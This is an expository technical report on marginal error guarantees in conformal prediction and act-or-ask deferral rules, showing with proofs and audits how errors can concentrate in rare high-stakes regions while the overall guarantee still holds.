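# Marginal error guarantees and rare high-stakes failures

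## What does a marginal error guarantee promise?

A marginal error guarantee limits how often a system errs, averaged over all the inputs it will receive. A hospital might require that software reading chest X-rays report a wrong finding on its own in at most 5% of cases. A firm might require that an automated assistant take a wrong step without consulting anyone on at most 2% of requests. Machine-learning models do not come with such guarantees. Few can be analyzed mathematically in a direct way, and a neural network's confidence score is often a poor guide to the chance that its output is right.

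Statisticians get around this by testing the model without examining its internal workings. They run it on labelled examples that were not used in training, measure its errors, and use the results to set a threshold. The best-known family of such methods is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. An older line of work concerns predictors that may decline to answer; *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between error and rejection. Both are used in systems that act alone when the estimated risk is low and otherwise ask a human.

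Marginal error guarantees are attractive because they require few assumptions. They are distribution-free, meaning they are valid whatever probability distribution produced the data, and they hold for a finite number of examples and for any model, good or bad. But they bound an average, so what they guarantee depends heavily on what the average is taken over.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a doctor wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, an example from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A model f, trained on earlier patients, predicts the drop from a patient's age, history and symptoms. The doctor also has records of n further patients with known outcomes, none of whom figured in the training. These records are the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical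 Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, set out the procedure, known as split conformal prediction, roughly as follows:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when outcome y looks odd for a patient with features x. A common choice is the size of the model's miss, |y − f(x)|.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration patients.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
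4. For a new patient with features x, output the set of all outcomes y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 999 calibration patients and α = 2%, the threshold is the 980th smallest miss. If that miss is 7 mmHg, the doctor quotes every new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 7 mmHg. With fewer than 49 calibration patients, the required rank exceeds the number of patients, so the threshold is infinite and the interval contains every possible value.

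Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer, and the proof that it is at least 1−α uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose for simplicity that no two of the n+1 scores, including the new patient's, are tied. If the patients arrived in no meaningful order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n+1. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than q, which happens when it is among the k smallest, where k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. Coverage is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α. In the example it is 980/1000, or 98%. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

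The argument doesn't depend on how good f is. A bad model produces large misses, so q is large and the intervals are wide, but the 98% guarantee still holds.

The argument rests on "no meaningful order", a condition called exchangeability. Data are exchangeable when shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Last year's calibration data and this year's requests may well not be, if the mix of requests has changed in between. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) face this problem when calibrating an agent that operates a mobile phone, because apps and operating systems change and successive actions within a task depend on each other. They reweight the calibration data towards the apps now in use and keep whole stretches of a task together when splitting the data.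 Such repairs help only to the extent that the weights are right. Everything below assumes exchangeability.

### The act-or-ask rule

An agent that operates a phone can't act on a set of plausible answers, because it has to either tap the button or not. Feng and colleagues therefore train a second model to give each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. The agent acts only when the score is at or below the deference threshold, λ. Otherwise it defers, which may mean asking the user to confirm.

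The loss on a request is 1 when the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Deferral always costs 0, whatever the human then decides. To set λ, the designer goes through the calibration set and counts, for each candidate threshold, the examples on which the system would have acted and been wrong. The rule is to take the largest λ for which

(number of calibration errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The candidates should come from a finite list, so that a largest one exists. If none satisfies the inequality, the system defers on everything. With 999 examples and α = 2%, the rule allows up to 19 calibration errors, since (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) is exactly 2%.

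This is a special case of the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which also handles losses between 0 and 1. Their proof explains the "+1". Suppose the designer could also see the right answer to the new request, and so had n+1 complete examples. Let λ* be the largest threshold at which at most α(n+1) of them are wrong actions. By exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of these examples, so its chance of being a wrong action at λ* is at most α. The designer can't see the new answer, so the "+1" counts the new request as an error in advance, which ensures that the chosen λ is never higher than λ*. Lowering the threshold can only turn actions into deferrals, so the chance of a wrong action stays at or below α.

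The last step requires the system to be fixed. If the designer retrained the model or rebuilt the risk score after looking at the calibration errors, the new request would no longer be interchangeable with the old ones. The loss must also move in only one direction as λ falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

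In practice, the rule works roughly as the theorem implies. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, with a separate threshold for each of 14 findings and a target of 5%. When the classifiers decided every case, they were wrong about infiltration on 21.9% of test images and about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) on 17.0%. With calibrated deferral, wrong unassisted decisions fell to 3.5% and 3.9% of images. For an enlarged heart, the error rate was 3.8% both without deferral and with calibrated deferral, although a plain cut-off on model confidence lowered it to 1.5%. This is because the rule selects the largest permissible λ, which does not reduce errors that the target already allows.

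### Errors per request and errors per action

The act-or-ask guarantee bounds the chance that a request leads to a wrong unassisted action. This chance is calculated over all requests, including those on which the system deferred. A user who has just watched the system act may instead care about the share of its actions that are wrong.

The error rate per request and the error rate per action can differ greatly. If a system receives 100,000 requests and takes 2,000 wrong actions, its error rate per request is 2%. If it acted on 80,000 of the requests, its error rate per action is 2.5%. If it acted on only 10,000, the rate per action is 20%, and the guarantee on the rate per request still holds. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the rate per request marginal deployment risk and the rate per action selective deployment risk. They recommend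 the first when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and the second when the system should act only on low-risk cases.

A limit on the share of proposed actions that cause harm is easy to confuse with a limit on the share of executed actions that do. The formula in *CORA* bounds harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions, but Feng and colleagues describe a 1% setting as ensuring that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". If the agent executes half of the actions it proposes, the formula permits up to 2% of executed actions to be harmful.

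The rate per action is also harder to bound. It is a ratio whose denominator, the number of actions taken, is itself random, a difficulty that *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) puts at the centre of its analysis. Lowering λ removes right actions along with wrong ones, so the ratio can go up, and the proof above no longer applies. Methods for the ratio do exist. Bai and Jin give one that controls its expected value, and earlier work by Geifman and El-Yaniv chooses a threshold that keeps it under a target with a stated confidence. (This literature uses "coverage" for the share of inputs on which the system acts, an unlucky clash with the conformal sense of the word.)

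### Three averages

A marginal guarantee averages over three sources of randomness: the draw of the calibration set, which input arrives, and the outcome for that input. The outcome can vary even for the same input, since two patients with identical records may respond differently to the same drug.

The designer draws the calibration set once and keeps the threshold it produces, so the deployed system has a particular long-run error rate, which may be above α. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage in split conformal prediction follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), where n is the number of calibration examples. This holds when the draws are independent, there are no ties, and (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number. For 999 examples and α = 2%, the standard deviation is about 0.44 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in eight would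 leave the long-run error rate above 2.5%.

jjcherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, a blog post, draws a deflating conclusion from this. The conformal correction is of order 1/n, the luck of the draw is of order 1/√n, and for large n the second swamps the first. The point seems right. With 999 examples the naive rule, which simply keeps calibration errors at or under 2%, tolerates 19 errors, exactly as many as the corrected rule. The correction matters when data are scarce. With 50 examples the naive rule would tolerate one error, and the average error rate could then reach 2/51, or 3.9%, while the corrected rule tolerates none.

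A designer who dislikes this gamble can use a stronger guarantee. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) contrasts marginal coverage with the tolerance region, an idea from the 1940s that guarantees a given coverage with a given confidence over the draw of the calibration set. To be 95% confident that the long-run error rate is at most 2%, a designer with 999 calibration examples can allow at most 12 errors among them, instead of the 19 allowed under the marginal guarantee. The stronger guarantee requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not make a calibration set representative. The error limit is only modestly stricter, and the difference shrinks as n grows.

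More calibration data do not similarly help with the averaging over inputs. The marginal error rate is the average of the error rates for each kind of input, weighted by how common that kind is, and the guarantee constrains only this average. In the example of Barber and colleagues, the doctor's 95% intervals might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the error rate across all patients stayed at or below 5%. A conditional guarantee rules this out by bounding the error rate at each input, or within each of a stated set of regions. Marginal coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α, where C(X) is the prediction set. Conditional coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for almost every x.

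Even the conditional version averages over outcomes at a single input. A patient would know that 95% of people exactly like them get an accurate interval, but not whether they are among the 95%.

| Guarantee | Calibration set | Input | Outcome at that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | averaged | averaged | averaged |
| Tolerance region | holds for most draws, with stated confidence | averaged | averaged |
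| Conditional | averaged | fixed, or confined to a stated region | averaged |

### A running example

Suppose an assistant for a large organisation will receive 100,000 requests. For each request it estimates the risk of acting wrongly, acts alone if the estimate is at most λ, and otherwise asks a human. The designers set λ by the act-or-ask rule with α = 2%, and the requests are exchangeable with the calibration examples.

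The guarantee is per request, so the expected number of wrong unassisted actions over 100,000 requests is at most 2,000, or 2%. Bai and Jin note that the bound adds up in this way over any number of requests. With 999 calibration examples, random variation in the calibration sample alone could shift the total by about 440 in either direction.

Now suppose that 1% of the requests, 1,000 in all, fall in a high-stakes region, a set of inputs on which an error does far more harm than elsewhere. They might be instructions to make large, irreversible payments. The other 99,000 are routine, and a mistake on one of them wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. The designers calibrated a single threshold λ for both kinds of request together, and counted a wrong action on either kind as a loss of 1.

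## How badly can a system fail in a rare region while the guarantee holds?

The system can fail on every request in the rare region. The guarantee in the running example allows an expected 2,000 wrong unassisted actions over 100,000 requests. The assistant could get all 1,000 high-stakes requests (the large payments) wrong, along with 1,000 routine ones. Its error rate would then be 100% on large payments, about 1% on everything else, and exactly 2% overall.

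The general limit takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a region contains a share π of all inputs, and the system's error rate inside it is r. Errors in the region contribute πr to the overall rate, and errors elsewhere can't contribute less than zero, so πr ≤ α. Therefore

r ≤ min(1, α/π).

A system that makes all its errors inside the region reaches this limit, so nobody can tighten it without further information. For α = 2% it works out as follows:

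| Region's share of inputs (π) | Highest error rate the guarantee allows there |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

Once the region's share is no larger than α, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing.

A designer could respond by lowering α for all requests. To keep the error rate on the high-stakes 1% at or below 5%, α would have to be 0.05%, or 50 wrong actions in 100,000 requests. Under the act-or-ask rule, the system then couldn't act at all with fewer than 1,999 calibration examples, because even zero calibration errors would not satisfy the inequality. With enough examples, it would still defer on many routine requests where a mistake wastes a few minutes.

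The limit applies to any subset of cases, including those identifiable only once the right answer is known, such as patients who turn out to have a disease. Several of the audits below group cases this way.

### A bound that holds for most inputs

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, turns the arithmetic round and asks how many inputs can have poor coverage, wherever they lie. Let p(x) be the coverage at input x, averaged over calibration sets and outcomes. For any δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1−δ of inputs satisfy

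p(x) ≥ 1 − α/δ.

The proof uses Markov's inequality. The miss rate 1 − p(x) averages at most α over all inputs. If more than a fraction δ of inputs had a miss rate above α/δ, they alone would raise the average above δ × α/δ = α. The same argument applies to wrong unassisted actions.

With α = 2%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 80%, and at least 96% have coverage of at least 50%. At δ = 2% the guaranteed coverage falls to zero, and for smaller δ the formula gives a negative number. The bound therefore guarantees no coverage for the worst-covered 2% of inputs, a group twice the size of the high-stakes region. Colombo notes that this gap is why the bound doesn't contradict the theorems ruling out distribution-free guarantees at every input. Even where the bound is informative, it doesn't identify which inputs it leaves out.

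A second bound, based on Cantelli's inequality, also uses the variance V of p(x) across inputs. For α below one half, at least a fraction 1−δ of inputs satisfy

p(x) ≥ 1 − α − √(V(1−δ)/δ).

If coverage hardly varies across inputs, V is close to zero and nearly every input has coverage of almost 1−α or better. If V is unknown, the designer can substitute its largest possible value, α(1−α), but the resulting Cantelli bound never improves on Markov's. The two bounds coincide at δ = α, and Markov's is tighter for every larger δ. With α = 2% and δ = 10%, Markov's bound guarantees coverage of 80%, while the worst-case Cantelli bound guarantees only 56%. If the designer knew that coverage had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the Cantelli bound would rise to 92%.

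A small failing region has little effect on V. Colombo estimated V for four conformal methods on four datasets with α = 5%, and the averages ranged from 0.007 to 0.015. A region that held 1% of the inputs and always failed would produce a variance of about 0.009, so estimates of this size don't rule out such a region, or one slightly smaller. The estimates are also noisy. The estimator takes the share of hits among an input's nearest neighbours, about log n of them. With 1,000 examples that means six neighbours, and chance alone would give a variance of about 0.008 even if coverage were 95% everywhere. Colombo's theorem includes a term for the estimator's error, but the experiments set that term to zero, and Colombo acknowledges that no finite-sample limit on the error exists without further assumptions.

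### Why errors gather in rare regions

The guarantee allows errors to concentrate in rare regions, but a system might still spread them evenly. In practice, several things push errors towards rare regions.

One cause of failure in a rare region is the shortage of training data. Standard training minimises average error, so a region with 1% of the examples has about 1% of the influence on the model. The model then applies patterns it learned elsewhere, which may not fit. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that looks for fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

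Outcomes in a rare region can also be noisier. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found this in forecasts for people with Alzheimer's disease, where large errors are more common among the severely ill. More calibration data from the whole population would not fix this, because the pooled threshold would only get closer to the population's value, which is too low for the severely ill.

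A pooled threshold can also allow errors on every high-stakes request. A calibration set of 999 requests would contain about ten high-stakes ones, and with α = 2% the act-or-ask rule allows 19 errors. If the assistant got all ten wrong, the rule would still raise λ, allowing up to nine more errors. Prediction sets have the same problem. A group's coverage is the share of its scores at or below the pooled threshold, so a group falls short exactly when it needs a higher threshold than the population does. Zhong and colleagues show that the shortfall can be at most α(1−π)/π, which is the α/π limit in another form. With a 90% target, a group that makes up half of the patients can fall short by at most 10 percentage points, while one that makes up a tenth can fall short by the full 90.

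A good risk score helps limit failures in rare regions, because the system defers if the estimated risk rises on unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that small samples lower a model's confidence, so a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. The paper presents this as a problem, and it is a burden for a minority that wants a quick answer, but it is what the designer wants for large, irreversible payments. A rare region is most dangerous when the system is confidently wrong there, because it then doesn't defer.

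### How far coverage falls in practice

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied split conformal prediction with a 90% target to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but the prediction set included the correct label for only 50.8% of water jug photographs, compared with 99.2% of flamingo photographs. The classes are roughly equal in size, so the gap is presumably because water jugs are harder to recognise. But each class holds only around 0.1% of the images, so the marginal guarantee can hold however low the coverage is for any one class.

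Coverage can fall much further when one class is both rare and hard. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested 15 public datasets on matters such as credit, fraud, medicine and machine failure. Each has two classes, and the rarer one is usually the costly one to miss. They combined seven kinds of classifier with three ways of adjusting the predicted probabilities, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. With a 90% target, coverage of the rare class averaged 30.5%. Four of the datasets show how this compares with the lowest coverage that the guarantee allows, 1 − α/π:

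| Rare class | Share of cases | Lowest coverage allowed | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card clients who default | 22.1% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defective software modules | 6.9% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Hazardous rock bursts in mines | 6.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Air-pressure failures in trucks | 1.7% | 0% | 0.8% (gradient-boosted models) |

The credit-card result is striking because defaulters are not very rare, at 22.1% of clients. Missed defaulters make up about 9.3% of all cases, so errors on this costly class account for nearly all of the 10% that the target permits.

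Even with coverage of 0.8%, the system could have sent most failing trucks to a human instead of passing them as sound. When a classifier is right 98% of the time, split conformal prediction keeps coverage close to its 90% target by returning an empty set, with neither label in it, in at least 8% of cases. An empty set counts as a miss, but the decision rule of Singh and colleagues sends the case to a human. Failing trucks are only 1.7% of the records, so most of them could be among the empty sets. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised average coverage of the rare class to 92.2%, while the share of cases sent to a human rose from 12.5% to 38.3%.

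Drug screening shows the same pattern. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports that overall coverage met a 90% target on four chemical datasets, but coverage of the rarer class was 64.8% for passage through the blood-brain barrier, 38.9% for one laboratory measure of toxicity and 4.2% for toxicity in clinical trials.

The Alzheimer's audit is closer to the running example because it grouped people mostly by what a doctor would know at the first visit. Zhong and colleagues used two forecasting models to predict biological and cognitive measurements 12, 24 and 48 months ahead, for 400 people in one cohort and 658 in another. They chose high-risk groups, such as people over 80 or with severe symptoms, before looking at coverage. In the abstract, they write that population-wide bands under-covered high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. In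 the body of the paper, however, they count a combination if either of two standard methods fell short. The pooled band alone failed in 44% of cases, and separate bands for each group, calibrated on very few people, failed in 71%.

The shortfalls were also much smaller than the guarantee would allow. On average, groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity fell short by 6.1 percentage points, and demographic groups did not fall short. In the first cohort, there were only 40 visits by people with the most severe dementia ratings. The pooled band covered 33 of them (82.5%), and the 90% target would have required 36. Coverage was 64% among people with severe ratings who also carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

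Their repair has three steps. First, the researchers give each group its own threshold, which makes the bands wider where misses are larger. This leaves about 17 calibration visits per group and forecast date. Second, they rotate the data through ten folds, score each fold with a model that did not train on it, and combine the scores, which raises the number to about 78. Third, they don't let any group's threshold fall below the pooled one. The repaired bands reached the target for 91% of high-risk groups. Their median width was 1.2 times that of a reference band, compared with 1.1 times for the original pooled band.

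The order of the steps matters, because coverage of the severe group fell from 82.5% to 75.0% when the researchers pooled the extra data but kept a single threshold. The repair also fell short in the smallest group, APOE4 carriers with severe ratings, who had about 12 calibration visits. Their coverage stayed near 91%, below the 95% target.

All of these audits drew calibration and test data from the same source. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested the effect of changing the inputs on CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that classify an image by matching it to text labels. They set thresholds on ImageNet photographs with a 90% target and then applied them to sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Overall coverage fell only to about 86%, but between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below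 70%, and the worst classes had 0%. With 50 sketches per class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance if its true coverage were 90%.

The switch to sketches breaks exchangeability, so the theorem no longer applies and the failure on sketches doesn't show that a class can fail while the guarantee holds. But even on held-out photographs, where the guarantee did apply, the worst class had coverage of about 20%. Some of that is chance, since the worst of 1,000 small samples will always look poor. Separate thresholds raised the figure to between 52% and 55%, which Sharma and Dutta say is within the range of sampling noise. On sketches, thresholds learned from photographs did not help the worst class.

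Raising the coverage target to 99.9% didn't help much either. Coverage for CLIP's worst class on sketches rose only to 31%, and the average prediction set then contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Larger models were more accurate, but the most accurate one still had coverage below 70% for 11% of classes. The failing classes were mostly those whose sketches the model classified badly. Accuracy on photographs barely predicted which classes would fail, so the designer could not have identified them from the calibration data with the measures the study tried.

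Deferral did better on coverage. When the system deferred every image whose prediction set contained more than five labels, coverage on the remaining 47% to 74% of images was between 88% and 90%. It achieved this by handing over hard images, which is reasonable if a human is available to take them.

### When more deferral widens the gap

Deferral protects a rare region only if the system's confidence drops there. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, a misleading cue usually accompanies a particular answer, such as a chest tube in X-rays that show lung fluid. They grouped the examples by answer and cue, trained ordinary models without the group labels, and made the models abstain increasingly often.

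Abstaining raised average accuracy on the remaining cases in all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group rose much less and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence bears on another, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where models judge hair colour from photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as abstention increased. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

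This happens because the worst groups contain many confident errors. Abstention removes the least confident answers first, which removes a disproportionate number of errors in most groups but leaves many in the worst ones. Jones and colleagues formalize this using the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. When a group's margins are symmetric around their mean and satisfy a mild condition on their shape, more abstention steadily raises the group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or above, and steadily lowers it if it starts below 50%.

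The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers at every threshold, but abstained without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group. The gaps shrank when the researchers trained models to perform about equally well in every group from the start, which requires group labels during training.

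These accuracies are rates per action, so they can fall when the system defers more, even though the number of wrong actions cannot rise. Suppose the assistant acts on 400 of the 1,000 large payments and gets 240 wrong. A stricter threshold might reduce this to 100 actions with 80 wrong. There are then a third as many errors, but the error rate per action has risen from 60% to 80%. Anyone who assumes a payment is safe because the assistant acted on it is now more likely to be wrong.

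*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that, for numerical predictions, more abstention lowers the mean squared error in every subgroup if the features the model uses already contain everything that group membership reveals about the outcome. A model that relies on a misleading cue will usually fail this condition. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) analyzes the extreme case in which the confidence score carries no information about errors within each group. Changing the threshold then has no effect on any group's error rate per action. A pooled rule can still meet its target, but only by changing the share of the system's actions that fall in each group.

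In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that track what students know abstained on about 20% of cases overall, with similar rates across gender categories (19% to 22%). They abstained more often for older students (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%). Similar abstention rates do not show that the answers the models do give are equally reliable across groups.

A group's error rate can also look low because the system rarely acted on cases from that group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a follow-up on image classifiers, therefore reports both the worst group's error rate and how much less often the system answers for its least-served group. It gives no error rate for groups with fewer than 25 answered images.

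## Why can no assumption-free method protect every input?

A guarantee that held at each input would rule out the failures described above. Methods with such a guarantee exist, but their intervals are too wide to be useful. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, concluded that exact coverage at each input is usually impossible to achieve and that designers should aim for approximate versions. Lei and Wasserman published a closely related proof in 2014. As Barber and colleagues restate the two results, any method that guarantees coverage at each input under every distribution produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose own probability is zero. This holds for any procedure, conformal or not.

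In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version that is easier to prove. It concerns continuous inputs, meaning that no single input has a positive probability, so the same input practically never occurs twice. Suppose a method's prediction set C(x) has coverage of at least 1−α at almost every input, whatever the distribution. Then for every distribution with continuous inputs, every input x and every outcome y,

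P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is over the draw of the n labelled examples and any randomness in the method. With α = 2%, a doctor's interval for a given patient would have to include a 10 mmHg drop in blood pressure with probability at least 98%, and likewise a 500 mmHg drop.

### The proof

The idea is to plant a tiny anomaly that the data almost never reveal.

1. Take any distribution P with continuous inputs, any input x and any outcome y, however absurd.
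2. Build a second distribution P′ that returns exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise draws from P. In symbols, P′ = (1−ε)P + εδ, where δ is the point mass at (x, y).
3. Under P′, the input x has positive probability. Since P itself never produces exactly x, the outcome at x is always y. The method promises coverage under every distribution, including P′, so with data from P′ the set C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1−α.
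4. A sample of n draws from P′ includes the anomaly with probability at most nε. Without the anomaly, the sample is just n draws from P. The probability that C(x) contains y can therefore differ by at most nε between the two distributions, so with data from P it is at least 1 − α − nε.
5. Step 4 holds for every ε above zero, however small. Letting ε shrink to zero gives 1−α.

With 999 examples and an anomaly that has a one-in-a-billion probability, nε is about one in a million. So the method has to behave almost identically under P and P′, and under P′ it has to allow for y.

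When outcomes can be any real number, the set must have infinite length with probability at least 1−α. Suppose its length is at most a with probability q. When it is, the set misses at least b of any interval of length a + b. The set misses each value with probability at most α, so the expected length missed is at most α(a + b). Therefore q ≤ α(a + b)/b, which approaches α as b grows, so q ≤ α for every finite a.

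One method that reaches this limit ignores the data. It returns every possible outcome with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise, so its coverage is exactly 1−α at every input. The theorem implies that, for continuous inputs, no method with the same guarantee can exclude any wrong answer more often than this one does.

Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the theorem also rules out a method that gives narrow intervals when the data are well behaved and wide ones when they are not. However smooth and regular P is, the method would still have to return useless sets on it, because the proof assumes only that P's inputs are continuous. The sets are useless because the guarantee must also hold for all the other distributions, which the method can't distinguish from P with n examples.

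### The same proof for a system that acts or asks

The act-or-ask version below is this report's adaptation of the textbook's theorem, which concerns prediction sets. Suppose the model and its risk score are fixed, and the designer uses n calibration examples to decide when the system may act. The designer wants the chance of a wrong unassisted action to be at most α at every input, under every distribution.

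Take any input x and an outcome y that would make the proposed action wrong. As before, mix P with a point mass of small weight ε at (x, y). Under the mixture, acting at x is always a mistake, so the system may act there with probability at most α. The calibration data look the same under P except with probability nε, and ε can be as small as we like. So under P too, the system may act at x with probability at most α.

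In the running example, the marginal guarantee allows an expected 2,000 wrong actions in 100,000 requests, while the pointwise guarantee allows an expected 2,000 actions in total, whether right or wrong. The pointwise limit applies even if the model would get every request right, because no calibration set can establish that it would.

A system with a single deference threshold must defer on everything for at least 98% of calibration sets. Whenever it acts at all, it acts on the inputs with the lowest estimated risk, and it may act on any one of those with probability at most 2%.

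The proof applies only to actions that some outcome would make wrong. Sending a large payment is one such action. Saving a draft for a human to review may not be, in which case the system can take that action freely.

### Protecting every region above a minimum size

A natural concession is to stop worrying about single inputs. Barber and colleagues asked for protection only in regions that hold at least a share δ of all inputs. Their condition is

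P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ R) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution and every region R with P(X ∈ R) ≥ δ. Setting δ = 1 gives back the marginal guarantee, and demanding the condition for every δ above zero gives back the conditional one. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, it would protect any subgroup that makes up a tenth or more of the patients, whether or not anyone had thought of that subgroup beforehand.

There is an easy way to achieve this, which is to run an ordinary marginal method at the error rate αδ instead of α. By the α/π limit from the previous section, the error rate in any region with a share of at least δ is then at most αδ/δ, which is α. This works just as well for wrong unassisted actions. With α = 2%, the price rises quickly as the protected regions get smaller:

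| Smallest protected region (δ) | Marginal error rate needed (αδ) | Wrong actions allowed in 100,000 requests | Fewest calibration examples at which the system can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2,000 | 49 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 200 | 499 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 20 | 4,999 |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 2 | 49,999 |

The large payments in the running example make up 1% of requests, so protecting every region of that size requires a marginal rate of 0.02%. With 4,999 calibration examples, the act-or-ask rule would allow no calibration errors. The threshold would have to lie below the risk score of every calibration request that the assistant would get wrong, so a single confident mistake could force the assistant to defer on nearly every request. Allowing 19 errors, as the original rule did with 999 examples, would require 99,999 examples, about as many as the requests the assistant will serve.

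More data would not remove the need to defer on many requests. Suppose the assistant is wrong on one in 1,000 requests in the half with the lowest risk scores. If it acted on that entire half, it would take an expected 50 wrong actions per 100,000 requests overall. That is well within the original limit of 2,000 but more than twice the new limit of 20, so the assistant would have to defer on many of its safest requests.

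Running a marginal method at αδ is a crude solution, since it makes the system more cautious everywhere without finding out where caution is needed. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially nothing does better. Let L(1−t) be the shortest average length of any prediction interval with marginal coverage 1−t, chosen by somebody who knows the true distribution. Their Theorem 2 states that, with continuous inputs, any method that protects every region of share δ produces intervals with an average length of at least

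the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ).

At c = 1 this is L(1−αδ), the length of the best interval at the stricter marginal level. Smaller values of c describe a variant that uses an even stricter marginal method and occasionally returns an empty set at random. The lower bound is for an ideal interval, and a real marginal method may produce somewhat longer ones. But when the model fits well, split conformal prediction comes close to the ideal length, so there is little room for improvement.

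In the blood-pressure example, suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every patient, and an interval of plus or minus 7 mmHg covers 98% of them. That interval already covers 98% of outcomes for each kind of patient. A method that had to guarantee 98% coverage in every region containing 1% of patients, under every distribution, would still need an average width of about plus or minus 11 mmHg. The extra 4 mmHg on each side is needed because the method can't assume that the spread is constant.

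### Why a minimum size helps so little

Protecting every region of inputs is difficult even when the regions are as large as 1% or 10% and each would contain plenty of data. According to the textbook, this is because a promise about every region becomes a promise about every set of cases, including sets that nobody could identify without knowing the outcomes.

Suppose all 999 calibration examples and the new request are drawn at random from a list of ten billion past cases, which were themselves drawn from P. The chance of drawing any entry twice is below one in 20,000, so the draws are almost indistinguishable from 1,000 fresh cases from P. The list is itself a distribution, so the guarantee must hold for it too. When inputs are continuous, no two entries share an input, so any collection of entries is also a collection of inputs, and the guarantee applies to it if it is large enough. The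 entries on which the prediction misses form one such collection. Making the list longer removes the remaining discrepancy, so the same conclusion holds for P.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an interval that covers 95% of outcomes at every input, with normally distributed noise. The interval misses the other 5% of cases, so its coverage on them is zero. Even this ideal interval therefore doesn't satisfy what the relaxed guarantee implies when δ is 5%.

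The same argument can also be adapted to the assistant. Suppose its threshold hardly varies between calibration sets, and it acts wrongly on 0.5% of requests. Those requests and any other 0.5% together form a set that makes up 1% of all requests. The assistant acts wrongly on half of that set, far more than the permitted 2%. To avoid this, it must keep its wrong actions to 0.02% of all requests, so the crude solution is the only one for a system of this kind.

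Barber and colleagues suggest that this demand is stronger than patients need, since a patient cares about people similar to themselves, not arbitrary groups of strangers. They also study guarantees for a restricted family of regions, which can allow much smaller prediction sets if the family is simple enough.

### The theorem as a limit on statistical tests

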